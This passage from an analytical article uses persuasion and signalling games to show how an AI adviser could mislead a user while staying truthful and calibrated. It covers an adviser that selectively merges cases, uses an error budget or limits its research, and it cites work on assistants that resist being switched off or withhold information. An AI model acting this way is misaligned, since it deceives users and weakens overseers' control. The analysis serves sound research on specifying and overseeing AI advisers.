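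In the second example, the AI can speak only in public and cannot lie. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker must decide how hard to attack.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

An attacker who learns nothing chooses a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. If the AI knows the state, it will reveal that a strong defender is strong, because this prevents the attack. When the AI is silent, the attacker therefore infers that the defender is weak, as in unraveling under verifiable disclosure, and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, for an average of −3.5.

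Mattsson and colleagues note that neither result holds if the AI can commit to a policy in advance. Committing to silence would restore the defender's payoff of 2 in the second game, and a partly informative policy would do better. Suppose the AI commits to a public test that reports "strong" for 80 percent of strong defenders and 40 percent of weak ones. After "strong", the attacker believes the defender is strong with probability 2/3, which is just enough to deter an attack. After any other result, the probability is 1/4, and a minor attack is still as good for the attacker as a major one. If the attacker breaks both ties in the defender's favor, the defender gets 2.6 on average. Commitment helps the defender here because the AI advising her uses it to persuade her opponent, whereas in the court example the prosecutor used it to persuade the judge and took all the gain.

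## What the models imply for specifying AI advisers

People who write rules for an AI adviser need to know which rules would stop it from treating a user as the prosecutor treats the judge. Suppose an AI adviser in the prosecutor's place knows whether each defendant is guilty, gets a payoff of 1 for every conviction, and follows the prosecutor's best policy. Of every 1,000 defendants, 600 get an incriminating report, though only half of them are guilty, and the other 400 get a report that clears them. To give the adviser the best chance of complying with the rules, assume the incriminating report includes the sentence, "Half of the defendants who get this report are guilty."

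The table applies six requirements that a developer or regulator might impose.

| Requirement | Formal property | Result under the adviser's best policy | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Never state a falsehood | Every message is true in the state in which the adviser sends it | Both reports are true | Yes |
| 2. Be calibrated | When the adviser states a probability f, the event happens in a share f of cases | It states 0.5 for 600 defendants, of whom 300 are guilty, and 0 for 400, of whom none are | Yes |
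| 3. Leave the user no worse off than without advice | Her average payoff with advice is at least her payoff without it | 0.7 in both cases | Yes |
| 4. Publish the policy and keep to it | The user knows the probability of each message in each state, and the adviser sends messages with those probabilities | True by assumption | Yes |
| 5. Never send a message when another available one would leave the user closer to the truth | No message is deceptive in Sobel's sense | 300 innocent defendants get the incriminating report | No |
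| 6. Pursue the user's own objective | The policy gives the user the highest average payoff the adviser could provide | She gets 0.7 and could get 1 | No |

### Truth

The adviser complies with the ban on falsehoods because it needs only true statements. It could even say "this defendant is either guilty or innocent" about the 600. The judge would still convict, because she knows how the adviser chooses which defendants to say this about.

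The ban on stating falsehoods is much stronger if the adviser has to decide what to say case by case. If the judge knows that the adviser has the facts and never states a falsehood, the game is one of verifiable disclosure, and she always reaches the right verdict.

Checking an adviser's past answers for false statements would not show how much it had held back. Sobel points out that senders in Crawford and Sobel's model could make every message true by naming the interval that contains the state, and the receiver would still learn no more.

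Whoever writes the rule must also decide what counts as a falsehood. Sobel defines a lie by what the sender believes, but he notes that a law against lying may need an objective standard. By his definition, a language model that repeats an error from its training data would not be lying, though it would violate a standard based on accuracy.

Whether the adviser is lying also depends on how its report is worded. If it says "guilty with probability 0.5" and means its own estimate, it is lying about all 600 defendants, since it knows which of them are guilty. Requiring it to state its own estimate would therefore force it to reveal the truth. But an adviser that controls its own research could stop looking once the evidence was evenly balanced and report 0.5 sincerely.

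### Calibration

As a forecast, "guilty with probability 0.5" is perfectly calibrated, because half the defendants who get it are guilty. An adviser that said 0.3 about everyone would also be perfectly calibrated, and so would one that said 1 about the guilty and 0 about the innocent. The judge is right 70 percent of the time with either of the vaguer advisers and every time with the precise one, so a calibration test cannot show whether the advice is useful to her.

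Calibration does protect a user who takes forecasts at face value. A calibrated adviser cannot exploit her as the prosecutor exploited the credulous judge. A judge who acts on calibrated probabilities does at least as well on average as she would by giving every defendant the same verdict.

In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) work out how much a biased expert can gain while passing such a test. In each period of their model, the expert states a probability, the decision-maker acts, and both then see the outcome. The decision-maker knows neither the expert's policy nor the process that generates the outcomes. He compares the expert's past forecasts with the outcomes and follows her new forecast if the average gap is within a tolerance that shrinks over time. Otherwise he disregards it, and she incurs a penalty.

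Jain and Perchet illustrate the calibration test with rain forecasts. The weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8, so a truthful expert forecasts an 80 percent chance of rain after a rainy day and 20 percent after a dry one. She would also pass if she swapped the two cases a third of the time and announced 60 and 40 percent, because it would then rain on 60 percent of the days with the higher forecast (⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.6). She would fail if she announced 100 percent after every rainy day. An expert can therefore pass by merging cases and announcing their average, but not by claiming more certainty than she has.

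This is the same freedom a sender has in Bayesian persuasion. Jain and Perchet prove that if outcomes follow a stable random process and the penalty is high enough, the expert's best long-run payoff equals what she could get by committing to a policy in the corresponding persuasion problem. She never has to make a promise, because the penalty for failing the test outweighs anything she could gain by failing it. An adviser that knew whether each defendant was guilty could therefore get a judge to convict in 60 percent of cases, even if the judge had never seen its policy and checked only its record.

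In the paper's application, a financial platform forecasts whether the market will be in a high or a low state. The true probability of the high state is always 5 or 95 percent. Precise forecasts improve the platform's reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site as they look for more information. For some weights on these two aims, the platform does best by announcing 15 and 85 percent. It does this by giving the wrong one of the two forecasts one time in nine. Users who invest whenever the forecast for the high state is above 50 percent are then right 85 percent of the time instead of 95, and the platform still passes every test in the long run.

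A calibration test also needs known outcomes. An adviser on the weather or share prices soon builds a record, but a court may never learn whether a defendant was guilty. Passing the test also does not prove knowledge. Jain and Perchet cite a 1998 result by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra that even a forecaster who does not know how the outcomes arise can produce calibrated forecasts. A forecaster who does know can also profit from choosing which cases to merge.

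If the test tolerates small errors, the user can end up worse off than with no advice. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) gives the predictor an error budget, which limits the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. With a budget of zero, the predictor's problem is the same as in Bayesian persuasion. With a larger budget, if its payoff depends only on the forecast, the predictor does best with forecasts that are too high at the top of the scale, too low at the bottom and accurate in the middle.

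Suppose the budget in the court case is 0.05. The adviser can say "0.5" about 700 defendants, of whom 300 are guilty. The actual frequency of guilt among them is about 0.43, and the gap of 0.07 in 70 percent of cases uses up the budget. A judge who trusts the forecasts convicts all 700 and is right in only 60 percent of all cases. Each percentage point of tolerated error lowers her accuracy by two points.

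### Benefit and publication

Requiring an adviser to leave the user no worse off is a weak standard, because an adviser that says nothing meets it. Any adviser, however biased, also meets it if the user is rational, knows the adviser's policy and has the right prior.

A stricter version would protect the judge in every case instead of on average. The adviser could never turn a correct verdict into a wrong one, so it could not get any innocent defendant convicted. Since its payoff comes from convictions, it would reveal every guilty defendant, and the judge would always be right. But the same rule would ban the forensic test described earlier, which makes the judge right more often but leads her to convict some innocent people. Almost any useful advice under uncertainty will sometimes lead a person to a reasonable but wrong decision when they would have been right by luck without it.

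Publishing a policy lets the user interpret what she hears, but it also gives the adviser the power to commit. If the adviser can say anything, true or false, the judge is right 70 percent of the time with or without a published policy. If it cannot state falsehoods, publication lowers her accuracy from 100 to 70 percent, because the adviser can then commit to staying silent about some defendants instead of revealing everything. A publication rule therefore needs to restrict which policies an adviser may publish. It also has to hold the adviser to what it publishes, since nothing in He and colleagues' setup held their persuaders to the policies they described.

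### The best message of the same length

In the court case, only two kinds of policy satisfy the requirement that no other available message would leave the user closer to the truth. If two messages lead the judge to different probabilities of guilt, the adviser must send the one that leads to the lower probability for every innocent defendant and the other for every guilty defendant, which reveals the truth. Otherwise, every message leaves her probability of guilt at 0.3. The requirement excludes this second kind of policy only if the available messages include plain statements, such as "this defendant is innocent", that the user would understand and believe.

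Outside the court case, the requirement is too strict. A doctor's AI adviser might summarize a 40-page patient file in one paragraph. Quoting the whole file would nearly always leave a reader willing to finish it closer to the truth, so nearly every summary would count as deceptive. The same problem arises whenever there are fewer signals than states, because even partners with identical interests then send some signals that are misleading in the sense Martínez discusses.

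A fairer comparison is with the best message of the same length. Suppose the adviser does not know whether a defendant is guilty but has three independent findings. The judge has time to hear only one, and she treats it as the only evidence.

| What the judge hears | How the finding bears on guilt | Her posterior probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| His fingerprints match | 4 times as likely if he is guilty | 0.63 |
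| He had a motive | Twice as likely if he is guilty | 0.46 |
| A camera recorded him elsewhere | 16 times as likely if he is innocent | 0.03 |
| All three findings | | 0.18 |

The camera footage leaves her estimate closest to 0.18, the probability that the whole file supports. An adviser that mentions only the footage therefore follows the rule, although it leaves out two findings that point toward guilt. Mentioning only the fingerprints would break the rule, even if what the adviser says is true. With room for two findings, the adviser would have to add the fingerprints to the footage, which would bring her estimate to 0.10.

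The repaired requirement is that an adviser must not send a message if another of the same length, which the user would understand and believe, would leave her closer to the truth about whatever her decision depends on. The requirement has to mention her decision because two summaries often cover different facts, and neither is closer to the truth overall. For example, one sentence about a drug could warn that it causes drowsiness or that it is unsafe in pregnancy. The better choice depends on whether the user drives for a living or is pregnant.

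If the adviser knows the user's aims, we can state the requirement in terms of her decision. Let I be everything the adviser knows, L the permitted length, a(m) the user's action after message m and u her payoff. The adviser must choose m so that, for every other message n of length at most L:

E[u(a(m), ω) | I] ≥ E[u(a(n), ω) | I]

This version requires the adviser to know what the user is deciding, how she weighs different errors and how she will respond to each message. In the example, a judge whose threshold for conviction is 0.5 isn't harmed by hearing only about the motive, because she acquits, as she would after reading the whole file, but a judge with a threshold of 0.4 would convict. At a threshold of 0.9, any of the three statements leads to an acquittal, so the decision version permits them all, though the fingerprints alone would still mislead the judge about how strong the case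 is. An adviser that doesn't know the user's threshold should therefore try to give her accurate beliefs or ask her what it is.

Two loopholes remain. If the adviser chooses the summary's length, it can choose one too short to include the inconvenient finding, so the user should set the limit or be able to ask for more. The formula also takes the adviser's knowledge as given, so an adviser could comply by never looking for the footage. The requirement therefore has to cover the adviser's research as well as its summary.

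### An adviser with the user's own objective

Developers, unlike the judge, have some control over the adviser's payoff. If the adviser's payoff were the same as the judge's, the adviser would tell her which defendants were guilty, and she would always be right.

The **off-switch game** models an assistant built on this principle. A robot shares the human's payoff but does not know exactly what she wants. It can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then either allows the action or switches the robot off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a message at the start, in which the human tells the robot which option she prefers in each of several pairs. In the paper's example, she compares risottos with different amounts of butter.

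Suppose the robot thinks a new recipe is better than the usual one by 1 with probability 0.6 and worse by 1 with probability 0.4. Using it at once is worth 0.2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Deferring to a human who always recognizes the better recipe is worth 0.6, so the robot defers. If she chooses wrongly 30 percent of the time, deferring is still worth 0.3. But a robot certain that the new recipe was better would expect 1 from acting and 0.7 from deferring, so it would not defer. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the human makes such errors, the robot defers only if it is uncertain about her preferences. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that used a single best estimate of her preferences never deferred.

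They also show that the human has no reason to lie to the robot, because the robot uses her messages to serve her. The human is the sender in this result, but the same reasoning applies to an assistant that sends information to a user whose payoff it shares, because a message that lowered her payoff would lower the assistant's equally.

The result has limits even for the human. If she knows she is about to choose wrongly, she may do better by sending the robot a misleading message. Benavoli and colleagues expect this incentive to disappear when the two interact repeatedly, but they leave the proof to future work. They also assume that both players know the robot's prior. If sending a message lowers payoffs, a robot that is certain of her preferences never defers, even to a human who makes no mistakes.

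An assistant with the user's goals may also have good reasons to withhold information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) identifies three such reasons in a model where an assistant and a human each see only part of the situation. First, hiding one thing may be the only way to communicate something more important. For example, an assistant that can communicate only by choosing which product pages a shopper sees might hide the page of a faulty product. Second, the assistant might hide information to learn the human's preferences from her choices, though it has no need to if she can state them. Third, it might simplify a decision that she would be more likely to get wrong with all the facts.

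The last of these reasons creates a conflict between the two requirements that the prosecutor's policy failed. An assistant that pursues the user's objective might leave her with less accurate beliefs because they lead her to better decisions. A user who wants accurate beliefs for their own sake would object, but the assistant's representation of her objective may not include that wish.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an assistant that shares the human's payoff may avoid being switched off when each of them sees only part of the situation. Shared goals therefore do not guarantee that the human stays in control.

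Users may not have a single objective for an adviser to share, either. Developers commonly train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that this forces people to choose even when they find the answers incomparable. They may then choose differently on another day, and a system that assumes they can rank any two answers will treat the change as an error. A patient who can't rank a longer life against a less painful one isn't mistaken, and an adviser that picks one aim for her is no longer pursuing her objective.

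### Whether an AI adviser can commit

Researchers disagree about which game an AI adviser is playing. Hasani Balyani and colleagues model it as cheap talk, because language models give advice after seeing the relevant facts and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders have verified. Yachbes and Tardos assume that the adviser commits to a policy the user knows, as in Bayesian persuasion. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) also favors Bayesian persuasion, at least for models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. On this view, training sets the model's policy before anyone uses it, much as the prosecutor chooses his investigation in advance.

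Commitment requires both a fixed policy and a user who knows that policy, and fixed weights provide only the first. Suppose a company trains the court adviser in private. If the judge convicted whenever she heard "guilty", the company would do best by training the adviser to say "guilty" about everyone. A judge who expects this acquits, as under cheap talk. She cannot respond to a policy she has not seen, so the company gains nothing from having fixed it.

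Published rules and independent testing can help users learn an AI adviser's policy, meaning how often it gives each report in each state. A tester can run a fixed model on thousands of cases with known answers and publish these frequencies, which is hard to do with a human adviser. The results apply only if the model behaves the same way with users, and an operator's hidden instructions can change its policy without changing its weights. Model updates are less of a problem in principle. Emmons and colleagues show that a user can form calibrated beliefs about a changing assistant if she knows how the environment works, the assistant's initial policy and the rule by which it changes. Few users of commercial models know any of these in detail.

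The table matches six situations to the closest model and gives the result in the court case for an adviser that wants convictions.

| Situation | Closest model | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers have confirmed a published policy, and weights and instructions stay fixed | Bayesian persuasion | 60% | 70% |
| A published policy applies, but hidden instructions sometimes override it | Partial commitment | 60% if the policy applies in at least 4/7 of cases, otherwise 0% | 70% |
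| The user cannot inspect the policy but knows the adviser's incentive | Cheap talk | 0% | 70% |
| The user cannot inspect the policy and believes what the adviser says | Credulous receiver | 100% | 30% |
| The adviser decides case by case and cannot state falsehoods, and the user knows it has the facts | Verifiable disclosure | 30% | 100% |
| Outcomes become known, and users ignore an adviser that fails a calibration test | Jain and Perchet's forecasting game | 60% | 70% |

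The same adviser can be in different rows for different users. A hospital that has tested a model on thousands of past cases knows its policy well enough to treat the model as a committed sender. A patient who asks that model a question at home may know nothing about its policy or its operator's incentives. If she believes every answer, she is in the position of the credulous judge.
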